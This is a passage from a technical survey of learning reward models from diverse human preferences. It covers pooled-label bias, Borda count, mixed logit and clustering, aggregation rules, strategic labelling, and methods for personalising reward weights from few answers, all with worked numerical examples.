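- $\alpha$ is the share of answers that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it.

Saravanan and colleagues assume that people with no preference choose A or B with equal probability when they have to choose, which leaves $m$ unchanged. The share of labels for A is then $(1+\mu)/2$, so anonymous choices reveal $\mu$. These choices limit $\alpha$ and $\tau$ only through $\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|$ and $\tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$. In the earlier example with a 51/49 split, $\mu$ is 0.02 and $\tau$ could be anything from 0 to 0.9996.

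Two changes to the questionnaire separate the groups:

| Group behind a 50/50 split | τ | α | Chance that a person changes their answer when asked again | Share who abstain if they can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torn | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Indifferent | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

A developer needs both repeated questions and an "abstain" option to distinguish camps, torn people and indifferent people. Repeated questions only separate the camps from the other two groups, and the "abstain" option only identifies the indifferent people.

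Repeated questions also measure $\tau$ when the group is a mixture. Take two forced answers, each coded 1 or −1. Their product is 1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree, so the probability of disagreement is $(1 - \mathbb{E}[\text{product}])/2$. If the answers come from two randomly chosen people, they are independent with mean $\mu$, and the expected product is $\mu^2$. If they come from the same person, the expected product for that person is $m^2$, which averages $\mu^2 + \tau$ across people. Therefore

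$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2} - \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

If two people disagree 50% of the time and one person contradicts their own earlier answer 20% of the time, $\tau$ is 0.6.

The rule assumes that a person's two answers are independent, given that person's tastes. Someone who remembers the earlier answer and repeats it will look more decided than they are, which inflates $\tau$. A high $\tau$ also doesn't prove that people have different values. Two people may consistently disagree because they interpreted the instructions differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses annotators' inconsistency for a related purpose, to diagnose whether their labels are valid preferences at all.

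It is uncertain how many labels are needed. Saravanan and colleagues simulated questions of the three kinds and sorted them reliably with 512 anonymous labels per question, plus at most 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with an "abstain" option. For a single question of the same difficulty, their general guarantee at 95% confidence would require about 36,000 labels, 9,000 repeated pairs and 570 answers with the option to abstain. Such bounds usually overstate the amount of data needed, but real annotators may require more than the simulations did, because the simulations followed the theory's assumptions exactly.

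### Pooled weights are not average weights

Pooling also distorts the weights. Suppose the only criterion is detail and the first response in each pair has one unit more of it, so $d = 1$. In a group of annotators, 30% have a weight of +5 and 70% have a weight of −1. The average weight is $0.3 \times 5 - 0.7 \times 1 = 0.8$, and a person with that weight would pick the more detailed response 69% of the time. The group picks it with probability

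$$0.3\,\sigma(5) + 0.7\,\sigma(-1) = 0.298 + 0.188 = 0.486.$$

A single weight fitted to these labels is $\ln(0.486/0.514)$, or about −0.06, which has the opposite sign from the group's average weight. The enthusiasts already pick the more detailed response 99% of the time, so a stronger preference would hardly change their choices. If their weight were 10 instead of 5, the group's average weight would rise to 2.3, but the fitted weight would still be about −0.05.

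The fitted weight also depends on which pairs the annotators see:

| Difference in detail, d | Share who pick the more detailed response | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.9% | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 54.2% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 48.6% | −0.06 |
| 3 | 33.3% | −0.23 |

For very similar responses, the fitted weight is close to the true average of 0.8. The logistic function is almost a straight line near zero, so averaging people's choice probabilities is almost the same as averaging their weights. In principle, anonymous choices are therefore enough to estimate the average weights if the criteria are known and completely determine the reward. In practice this takes many labels, because choices between such similar responses are close to coin tosses. Estimating the weight with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 40,000 labels at $d = 0.1$, compared with 400 at $d = 1$. The responses would also have to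 be nearly equal on anything people care about that is not among the listed criteria.

### Average reward and Borda count

Even this approach fails if the rewards of different responses are unrelated. Compare the 30/70 group with a group in which everybody has a reward gap of −0.06. Both groups pick the more detailed response 48.6% of the time, but the average gap is 0.8 in the 30/70 group and −0.06 in the other. No method can rank the two responses correctly for both groups from those labels. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this impossibility for people who always pick the response they like better. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extended it to every continuous model of choice, including Bradley–Terry.

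Siththaranjan and colleagues also worked out what standard training learns instead. The *Borda count* of a response, named after a voting rule, is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another response. Suppose every pair is equally common in the data and every response $a$ has its own free reward $r(a)$. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of people who pick $a$ over $b$. At the best fit, the slope of the loss is zero, which means that

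$$\sum_b p(a,b) = \sum_b \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

for every response $a$. The left side is proportional to the Borda count. The right side increases with $r(a)$, so a response with a higher Borda count always gets a higher reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count and average reward rank responses in the same order if people's departures from the average reward have the same distribution for every response (and a mild technical condition holds). The two rankings can differ when some responses divide people more than others. Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid scheme for low-income students. If 80% of labels favour answers that leave the grants out, training favours those answers too, even though the information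 is very important to low-income students and only a small nuisance to the majority. Borda count gives less influence to extreme preferences, which is a drawback here, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which the winner is a compromise that nobody likes much. Three equally common types of user rate summaries of different lengths:

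| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Average chance of beating the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward and the highest Borda count, although the margin is tiny.

The result can also change with the mix of responses in the dataset, because a response that appears more often counts for more in the other responses' averages. In another of their examples, raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. To find out how common such reversals are, they estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 of the questions, some change in the mix of options altered the Borda ranking, and for 136 it altered the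 winner. Most of the rankings were therefore stable, but collecting more labels would not stabilize the rest.

Pooled labels can reveal which responses divide people if each response appears in many comparisons. A response that some people love and others hate wins about half of its comparisons against good and bad alternatives alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore fit a mean and a standard deviation for each response's reward. Fang and colleagues later added quality thresholds to the same kind of model. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained their model on HH's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, differences between the means explained 53% of the variation in reward, compared with 89% for the helpfulness labels alone and 77% for the harmlessness labels alone. The method thus detected the conflict between the two criteria even though the training data didn't mark which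 criterion each label was for. But the fitted standard deviation combines disagreement between people with each person's own inconsistency, so it doesn't measure $\tau$.

### Recovering the average with a little more information

Knowing that two labels came from the same person helps even if we don't know who the person is. Let $g$ be a person's reward gap on some pair and $\bar g$ the average gap across people. Shirali and colleagues expand the pooled choice probability as

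$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(g)] \approx \sigma(\bar g) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar g)\,\mathrm{Var}(g).$$

Standard training uses only the first term. The variance can be estimated from linked labels, which record which answers came from the same person, for much the same reason that repeated questions reveal $\tau$. Annotators need not answer the same question twice, because a model trained on linked answers to different questions can predict how often one person would give any two answers. The correction is designed for groups whose members differ only moderately. For the 30/70 group, three values of $\bar g$ satisfy the corrected equation (−1.88, −0.10 and 1.98), and none is near 0.8.

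We can recover the average exactly if one person of every type labels every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of everyone picking A versus everyone picking B are $e^{\sum_u g_u}$, where $g_u$ is the gap for type $u$. On the earlier pair, Ana's gap is 1.10 and Ben's is −0.60. When they agree, the log-odds that they both pick A are 1.10 − 0.60 = 0.50, and dividing by two gives their average gap of 0.25.

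This method discards every pair on which people disagree. With ten labellers in the 30/70 proportions, all ten would agree on about one pair in 10,000. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, no method that trains a language model directly on such labels can use the disagreements and still converge on the right answer. They suggest instead fitting a reward for each type and averaging the rewards.

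In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) recover the average from anonymous choices by also recording how long each choice took. They use the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology, in which evidence fluctuates at random but drifts towards the preferred option, and drifts faster when the reward gap is larger. The person answers when the evidence reaches a boundary. Without the response times, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

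With the boundary placed so that the choice probabilities match the 30/70 example, someone with a gap of 5 takes 0.10 units of time on average, and someone with a gap of −1 takes 0.23. If everyone had a gap of −0.06, they would all average 0.25. Decision times therefore differ between two groups whose choices look identical. Echenique and colleagues prove that their estimate converges to the average weight vector even if each person makes only one choice. The estimate also did about as well as a method that knew the true boundary, both on simulated data and on real choices between sooner and later rewards, while estimates from choices alone stayed biased.

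The response-time method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning that everyone is equally careful. With AI responses, people may also spend far longer reading two long answers than deciding between them. Echenique and colleagues discuss an adjustment for time not spent deciding, but standard preference datasets don't record response times, so it is unclear how well the method would work on them.

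### Hidden types and choices among three

An average says little about how people differ. To personalise, a developer would want the whole distribution of weight vectors: how many people like detail, how strongly, and what else they like. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that one choice between two responses from each person can't reveal this, even with infinitely many people. If half the people have weights $w$ and the other half have $-w$, the pooled probability is

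$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(w \cdot d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(-w \cdot d) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every pair. The result is the same whether $w$ is huge or zero, so a bitterly divided group looks like an indifferent one.

Asking each person to pick a favourite from three responses can distinguish a divided group from an indifferent one. Suppose a short, a medium and a long response have length scores of −1, 0 and 1. Half of the group has a weight of 3 on length and the other half has a weight of −3. The group splits evenly between any two of these responses, as an indifferent group would. With all three available, the short and long responses each get about 47.6% of the choices and the medium one gets 4.7%, whereas an indifferent group would give each a third.

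Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 econometrics theorem by Fox and colleagues. One choice per person, among three or more options, identifies the distribution of weights under three conditions: extreme weights are rare enough, the criterion scores vary in every direction around zero, and people's tastes are unrelated to which responses they see. The last condition could easily fail for data from a deployed chatbot, because people with different tastes ask different questions.

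They tested the idea on simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice. To find the types, they used *expectation–maximisation*, which alternates between estimating how likely each person is to belong to each type and refitting a language model for each type, giving more influence to the people who probably belong to it. Three-way choices raised accuracy for the two opposite types from 52% and 55% to 58% each, but lowered it for the remaining type from 65% to 63%. Accuracy reached 71–77% when the models were trained with the true types and more data. So although the types were identifiable in theory, the method didn't recover them accurately in this test. Some of the gain may come from the extra information in a choice among three options, whether or not the types are opposites.

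### Describing a group when labels have IDs

With annotator IDs and enough varied choices from each person, we can estimate how people differ without three-way questions. One way to describe the group is to give everyone the same *population weights* and let each person deviate from them:

$$w_u = \bar w + \delta_u, \qquad \delta_u \sim N(0, \Sigma).$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average weight vector, $\delta_u$ is the deviation of user $u$, and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how widely people differ on each criterion. Economists call this model a *mixed logit*. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) applies it to named properties of responses, such as length, tables and emoji. In simulations, the average estimates of standard deviations above 0.25 came within 5% of the true values. The method was less reliable for small standard deviations, so an estimate near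 zero doesn't show that people agree.

A normal distribution may also imply unrealistic tastes. If the weight on accuracy has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of people have a negative weight, meaning they prefer inaccurate answers. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* therefore also considers a version in which this weight cannot be negative.

A model can estimate the deviations for demographic groups instead of individuals. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) ranks language models by giving each one a baseline score plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. It then reweights the groups to match their census shares, which corrects for sampling problems such as too many young people. Estimating adjustments by group requires less data from each person, but it can't represent differences between people in the same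 groups.

Another method sorts people into clusters, each with its own weights. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assigns each person to the cluster whose weights make that person's choices most probable, and fits the clusters' weights to maximise the total likelihood. More clusters fit individual tastes better but leave fewer labels for estimating each cluster's weights. *MiCRo* (2025) lets each cluster's share of the group vary with the prompt, so people can disagree about politics but agree about cooking.

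Two clusters describe the group in the 30/70 example exactly. A normal distribution with the same mean (0.8) and standard deviation (2.75) implies that 61% of people like detail, when only 30% do, and that weights near 0.8 are the most common, when nobody has one. If tastes vary smoothly, clusters are worse, because they divide people into types at an arbitrary line. Chidambaram and colleagues concede that preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum, but defend types as a useful approximation. A developer can fit both descriptions and compare their accuracy on held-out data.

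### Combining individual rewards

A developer who can deploy only one language model has to combine people's rewards somehow. Park and colleagues first fit shared criteria and individual weights, as in the joint fit described earlier, and then combine the $N$ people's rewards for a response with

$$\mathrm{Agg}_a(r_1,\dots,r_N) = \frac{1}{a}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{a r_i}\Big).$$

As $a$ approaches zero, this becomes the average reward. A very negative $a$ gives the reward of the least satisfied person, and a very positive one gives the reward of the most satisfied. Park and colleagues favour this family because it satisfies six standard axioms of fairness and consistency from social choice theory, so the developer only has to choose $a$.

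Except for the average, these rules depend on facts we can't learn from people's choices. In the earlier example, response A gives Ana a reward of 1.10 and Ben 0.36, while B gives Ana 0 and Ben 0.96. The least satisfied person gets 0.36 from A and 0 from B, so A wins. Now suppose we score detail from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1. This adds 1.5 to both of Ana's rewards and 0.2 to both of Ben's, so nobody's choices change. But the least satisfied person now gets 0.56 from A and 1.16 from B, so B wins. The average reward is 0.25 higher for A under either scoring.

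Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a rule scores each response using only people's rewards for that response, and must rank responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the choices. Then the rule has to be a weighted average of those rewards, possibly plus a constant. Protecting the least satisfied person may still be the right goal, but it requires an assumption about what counts as zero reward for each person. For example, Park and colleagues assume in one theorem that everyone's rewards have the same lower bound.

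Averages also depend on assumptions. Dan's fitted weights are twice Ana's, so he counts twice as much in the average, even if the only difference between them is that he chooses more carefully.

### Strategic answers

If people know how a developer will combine their answers, some may answer dishonestly to gain influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count can be manipulated this way. Someone who wants A to beat a close rival B can falsely claim to prefer a terrible response to B, which lowers B's count. When a developer averages fitted weights, people can gain influence just by answering more consistently than they naturally would. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists robustness to strategic manipulation as an open problem.

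Park and colleagues analyse a setting in which people report how strongly they favour each answer, as probabilities that sum to one. The aggregation rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to sum to one. One labeller's true opinion of two answers is (0.6, 0.4), and everyone else's is (0.2, 0.8). With honest reports, the lowest values are 0.2 and 0.4, so the outcome is (1/3, 2/3). If the lone labeller exaggerates and reports (13/15, 2/15), the lowest values become 0.2 and 2/15, and the outcome is (0.6, 0.4), which is that labeller's true opinion.

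Their remedy is to charge labellers for the harm their reports do to others, as in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction. The developer picks the outcome with the smallest total distance from everyone's reported opinions. Each labeller then pays the others' total distance from that outcome, minus the smallest total the others could have had without that labeller. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the labeller's own report, so the only part of their loss they can influence is their own distance from the outcome plus everyone else's. The developer already minimises that sum when the labeller reports honestly, so lying can't help, whatever the others report.

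The proof applies only if labellers care solely about the cost and their distance from the outcome, and will trade one against the other at a known rate. The developer also needs a way to collect the cost. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could tax labellers or a company could adjust their pay, but acknowledge that most existing feedback systems impose no such cost.

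## Estimating weights from a few answers

A developer learns the criteria once, from many people's choices, but a new user starts with no labelled choices and may stop answering questions after ten or twenty. *Adaptation* means estimating that user's weights while the criteria stay fixed. The fit is ordinary logistic regression, which is easy to compute, but estimating the weights is difficult because so few choices contain little information.

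### How much ten answers reveal

The curvature matrix from the fit also measures precision. With enough data, its inverse approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights. For a single criterion, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n \cdot p(1-p)\cdot \overline{d^2}}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $\overline{d^2}$ is the mean squared difference between the two responses on the criterion.

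Suppose Ana's true weight on detail is 1.5, and she compares responses that differ only in detail, by 0.5 each time. Then $\overline{d^2}$ is 0.25, and $p(1-p)$ is close to 0.2. Each comparison adds about 0.05 to the curvature, so ten comparisons give a standard error of $1/\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 1.4, which is nearly as large as the weight itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 takes about 500 comparisons, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 2,000.

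The sign of a weight is easier to estimate than its size. Ana picks the more detailed response in 68% of these pairs. Over ten pairs, she has an 81% chance of picking it more than half the time, a 12% chance of splitting evenly, and a 7% chance of seeming to dislike detail. Ranking two responses requires only the sign of the reward gap, so predictions can be useful long before the weights are precise.

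With $K$ criteria and $n$ answers, the average squared error in the predicted reward gap is about $K/(n\,p(1-p))$, or $5K/n$ when $p(1-p)$ is 0.2. This applies to new pairs like those the user has already judged. Two criteria and ten answers give a typical error of 1, which is as large as many of the gaps in the earlier examples. Twenty criteria need 100 answers for the same precision, so a smaller basis proportionally reduces the number of questions each new user must answer. These formulas are only rough guides when $n$ is small, because the unpenalised estimate may not be finite.

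### Many raters or many answers from each

Learning the criteria raises a separate question about quantity: should a developer with a fixed budget for labels hire more raters or ask each rater more questions? Barreto and colleagues prove a bound that favours more raters. Let $m$ be the number of raters and $n$ the number of answers from each. For a given personalised reward model, the average loss on the collected data differs from the average loss over the whole population by at most

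$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\,\right], \qquad g = \ln(2/\delta),$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The loss lies between 0 and 1. $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the loss across one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average loss from one rater to another.

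More answers per rater shrink only the first variance, because $n$ doesn't divide the second. If the model happens to suit the 60 people we hired, asking them more questions will never reveal how badly it suits everyone else. Suppose $V_{\text{within}}$ is 0.04, $V_{\text{between}}$ is 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.05. A budget of 6,000 labels then gives these bounds:

| Raters | Answers from each | Bound on the error |
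|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0.062 |
| 600 | 10 | 0.015 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 0.008 |

With 60 raters and unlimited answers, the bound is still 0.061.

Taken literally, the bound implies that each rater should give only one answer. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be feasible and present the result as a guide to the trade-off. The bound also assumes that the model already has a weight vector for each rater, and one answer is far too little to estimate one. To cover adaptation as well, Barreto and colleagues treat fitting a person's weights as part of the model, which then needs a small set of answers from that person before it can predict anything. Each rater therefore has to give at least that many answers, plus some for checking the predictions.

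In their simulations, accuracy on new users rose as they increased the number of training raters from 20 to 100. They lengthened training in proportion, so each rater labelled about the same number of pairs. The total number of labels therefore grew too, so the experiment doesn't show how much adding raters would help if that total were fixed.

### How quickly a new user's predictions improve

The bound doesn't tell us how many questions a new user must answer. For that, Barreto and colleagues took the reward-feature model trained on 60 simulated raters, froze its 32 learned criteria, and fitted weights for 500 new users with their own likes and dislikes among the same 13 properties:

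| Answers from each new user | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

Most of the gain comes within 30 answers, although this estimate is uncertain (99% confidence interval ±7.9 points). Personalising after only five answers did worse than the pooled reward model, which scored 62.6% without personalisation. A developer who used these weights from the start would therefore give new users a worse service until they had answered between five and ten questions.

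Real users are less consistent than these, so they would probably need more answers. On the other hand, a method better suited to small samples might do well with fewer. Barreto and colleagues fitted 32 weights to ten answers without an explicit penalty. With so few answers and so many weights, the data are almost always separable, and only the limited number of small gradient steps kept the weights from growing.

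The weights also helped choose among new responses. With 30 answers per user, the reward-feature model and the pooled model each picked the best of up to 40 candidates. The reward-feature model's pick more often scored higher by the user's true scores, and its advantage grew with the number of candidates. In another test, existing reward models stood in for users, eight on one dataset and ten on another, each taking a turn as the new user. After 50 answers, the reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. However, Barreto and colleagues had removed every pair on which two or fewer of the stand-ins disagreed with the majority, so the test kept only the pairs where personalisation can help most.

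Barreto and colleagues also compared adaptation with showing a language model the user's past choices. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten labelled examples in the prompt to predict the user's next choice. Both models were about as accurate as random guessing. The researchers suspect that the predictions depended on the models' built-in judgements of response quality rather than on the examples, and those judgements have little to do with properties like the share of vowels. To check this, they created a user who always prefers the response that GPT-4 had rated more helpful. Gemini correctly predicted 63.4% of this user's choices without examples and 62.0% with ten. Both models date from 2024 and have since been replaced by much stronger ones. Few people choose answers by their share of vowels, so the main experiment is also a poor guide to how well prompting would predict human preferences.

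### Pulling estimates towards the group

After five answers, the best guess about a person should still depend mostly on what other people like. A ridge penalty centred on the population weights $\bar w$ does this:

$$\ell(w) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - \bar w\rVert^2 .$$

The ordinary ridge penalty is the special case $\bar w = 0$, which treats a new user as having no preferences until their answers provide evidence of some. Statisticians call the pull towards $\bar w$ *shrinkage*.

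If people's weights on a criterion are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the matching penalty is $\lambda = 1/s^2$. If $s = 0.5$, then $\lambda = 4$, and at 0.05 per comparison the penalty has the same influence as 80 comparisons. After ten answers, roughly 11% of the estimate comes from the user's own data and the rest from the population's weight. After 500 answers, the user's share is 86%. If people differ much more, with $s = 2$, the penalty is worth only five comparisons, and the user's share is two thirds after ten answers. The right amount of shrinkage depends on how much people differ, which a developer can estimate from earlier users by fitting $\Sigma$ in the mixed logit.

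For Ana's four choices, the fit with $\lambda = 1$ and a centre of zero gave (0.49, −0.48) for detail and warmth, compared with her true weights of (1.5, −0.5). If most people like both, with population weights of (1, 0.5), centring the same penalty on those weights gives (1.36, −0.05). The estimate for detail is now much closer to her true weight, but her dislike of warmth has almost disappeared from the estimate because it is unusual. Shrinkage reduces the average error across users but can increase the error for those who differ most from the rest.

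*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* applies shrinkage to 200 simulated users. The simulated platform is given the population's average tastes and how much people vary, and it updates its estimate for each user after every choice. It starts by showing what the average user would like best. After ten comparisons, it has closed 29% of the gap between that starting point and what it could achieve with the user's exact tastes. A real platform would also have to estimate the population's tastes, and the method assumes a user's tastes stay the same across prompts.

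*The Missing Coefficients* uses a probability distribution over weights for the same purpose as the penalty. In a simulation with six pairs of personas, each persona preferred the merged language model fitted to its own feedback over the one fitted to the other persona's.

### Learning a starting point

Another way to use the group is to start each new user's fit from good shared weights and stop early. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, choose the starting point by how well users' fits turn out after a short adaptation. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, is an application of *meta-learning*, which trains a model to learn new tasks quickly. Each user is a task. Training repeats four steps:

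1. Sample a few users and give all of them the shared starting weights $w_0$.
2. Move each user's weights one gradient step, using a tenth of that user's choices.
3. Measure the loss of the adapted weights on the user's other choices.
4. Change $w_0$ and the criteria in the direction that reduces this loss.

A new user needs only the first two steps, with all the available choices in the second.

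If we start Ana's weights at (1, 0.5) and take one step of size 1 on her four choices, they become (1.44, −0.17). This is close to the penalised fit of (1.36, −0.05), because a short fit can't move far from where it began. Unlike in ordinary shrinkage, training chooses the starting point $w_0$ for the accuracy it leads to after one step, so $w_0$ need not be the average of people's weights. Training also adjusts the criteria so that one step improves the weights as much as possible.

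Cai and colleagues worried that training would favour typical users, so they gave more influence to users whose loss stayed high after adaptation. They multiplied each user's loss $L$ by $\sigma((L-\tau)/\gamma)$, where the threshold $\tau$ is the median loss in the batch and $\gamma$ is 0.5. If the threshold is 0.7, a user with a loss of 1.2 gets a multiplier of 0.73 and a user with a loss of 0.2 gets 0.27.

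They then removed parts of the method and measured accuracy on PRISM users who were not in the training data:

| Version | All new users | Least accurate tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9% | 37.9% |
| Without extra influence for high-loss users | 64.5% | 37.2% |
| One network instead of weighted criteria | 63.8% | 37.2% |
| Weights trained for each user without meta-learning | 63.1% | 36.1% |

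Meta-learning mattered most. Without it, personalised weights did worse than a pooled reward model, which scored 64.2%. Giving high-loss users extra influence made little difference, and concentrating on only the worst tenth of each batch lowered overall accuracy without helping those users.

Accuracy is 38% for the tenth of users whose choices are predicted least accurately, below the 50% that guessing would give. Most of these users may have low accuracy by chance rather than because their preferences are unusual. The median PRISM participant made only 19 choices, and half of those are used for testing. If every user had nine test choices and were equally predictable, at 65%, the tenth with the lowest accuracy would still average about 37%. The same problem affects training, because a high loss on a few choices can come from unusual preferences, careless answers or chance.

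It is also unclear how much the adapted weights differ between users. Cai and colleagues adapt them with one step of the Adam optimiser, which changes each weight by roughly the learning rate (0.001 for PRISM). Unless the criterion scores are very large, users' weights would hardly differ from $w_0$. They also found that two criteria were only slightly better than one, and that using more than two brought no clear improvement. With one criterion, a user's weight can change the ranking of responses only by changing sign, so that version is close to a pooled reward model. Most of the method's accuracy thus seems to come from better shared criteria and starting weights.

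### A distribution for each user

A single weight vector doesn't show whether it was estimated from three answers or a hundred. Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, represents each user as a normal distribution in a 64-dimensional space of preferences. The centre is the estimate of what the user likes, and the width shows how uncertain that estimate is.

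An encoder network reads each of the user's comparisons separately and outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for every dimension. VRF combines them by giving more influence to the more certain ones:

$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

In one dimension, suppose the first comparison gives a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second gives a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The first counts four times as much, so the user's combined estimate has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.45.

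Each shared criterion also has a normal distribution in this space, which training adjusts. The closer this distribution is to the user's, as measured by the *Wasserstein distance*, the more weight the criterion gets. For these distributions, the square of the Wasserstein distance is the squared distance between the means plus the squared distance between the standard deviations. VRF divides this by the number of dimensions, and a softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. If two criteria have means of 1 and −1 and standard deviations of 0.5, their squared distances from our user are about 0.04 and 3.24, which give weights of 0.96 and 0.04 with a softmax temperature of 1. Computing a new user's weights therefore requires no fitting. It takes 0.6 milliseconds once the language model has processed the comparisons, compared with roughly 100 milliseconds for methods that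 use gradient descent.

During training, VRF also makes predictions less confident when the criteria disagree. Let $\mu_\Delta$ be the usual reward gap and $\sigma_\Delta^2$ the weighted variance of the criteria's separate gaps around it. The predicted probability is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_\Delta}{\sqrt{1 + \pi\sigma_\Delta^2/8}}\right).$$

Suppose a user has equal weights on two criteria. If the first response scores 1 higher than the second on both, the probability that the user prefers it is 0.73. If it scores 3 higher on one and 1 lower on the other, the average gap is still 1, but the probability falls to 0.65. Pairs on which the criteria disagree like this have less influence on training.

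Removing or replacing parts of VRF gave the following accuracies, averaged over users in the training data and new users. The users in PersonalLLM are simulated, each as a random mixture of ten reward models. TL;DR contains people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

| Version | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full VRF | 95.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% |
| Plain average of the comparisons | 94.9% | 62.2% | 61.1% |
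| No penalty for straying from the shared distributions | 93.3% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 92.6% | 61.1% | 58.2% |
| No penalty for criteria that are too similar | 91.7% | 61.2% | 58.2% |

Keeping the criteria separate and using the less confident loss mattered most on PRISM. Weighting comparisons by their certainty added less than a point on every dataset, although this step represents uncertainty about the user most directly.

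That step also misses an important source of uncertainty, which is conflict among a user's answers. The formula for $\sigma_u^2$ doesn't include the means, so a user whose answers point in opposite directions can get the same width as one whose answers all agree. The encoder can't correct for this because it processes one comparison at a time. The discount in the loss doesn't measure this uncertainty either, since it is the same for a user who is known to care equally about two criteria and one whose equal weights are a guess.

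The clearest evidence for sharing information between users comes from the most varied version of PersonalLLM, where each new user supplied nine comparisons. The pooled reward model predicted 90.5% of their other choices. LoRe, which fits each user's weights separately, predicted 88.6%, and PReF predicted 81.1%, compared with 94.4% for users in its training data. VRF predicted 95.1%. As in Barreto and colleagues' experiment, fitting personal weights to too few answers was less accurate than using the same model for everyone. However, the simulated users suit VRF unusually well. Almost every user in this version follows just one of the ten reward models, so the task is mainly to identify which one, and VRF's closest-match rule is designed for that kind of problem.

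### Choosing which questions to ask

A developer can also get more from each answer by choosing the question. If a user has already compared many pairs that differ in detail, another such pair adds little. Shenfeld and colleagues have PReF ask about the pair whose reward gap is most uncertain. They start from a set of weight vectors that remain plausible given the answers so far, and look for the pair on which some plausible vector differs most from the current estimate. This amounts to finding the difference vector $d$ with the largest value of

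$$\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d},$$

where $H$ is the curvature matrix at the current estimate, with the ridge penalty $\lambda$ added to its diagonal.

Suppose a user has judged eight pairs that differ by 0.5 in detail alone and two that differ by 0.5 in warmth alone. With $p(1-p)$ at 0.2 and $\lambda$ at 0.1, $H$ has 0.5 and 0.2 on its diagonal, so $H^{-1}$ has 2 and 5. We can now compare three candidates for the next question:

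| Difference in detail | Difference in warmth | Uncertainty of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.35 |

PReF would choose the last one, which mostly concerns warmth. After the user answers, it refits the weights, updates $H$ and chooses the next question. It picks the first question at random.

The best direction is the eigenvector of $H^{-1}$ with the largest eigenvalue, along which the weights are least certain. PReF can try to generate a suitable pair of responses instead of searching for one. One response should have criterion scores equal to half this vector, and the other should have scores equal to minus half of it.

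The guarantee behind the rule is weak. The tightest known set of plausible weights uses a different curvature matrix for every candidate vector, which makes the search infeasible. Using only the matrix at the current estimate makes the search easy, but the proven size of the set then grows exponentially with the number of criteria. This exponential factor is the same for every pair, so it doesn't change which pair PReF selects.

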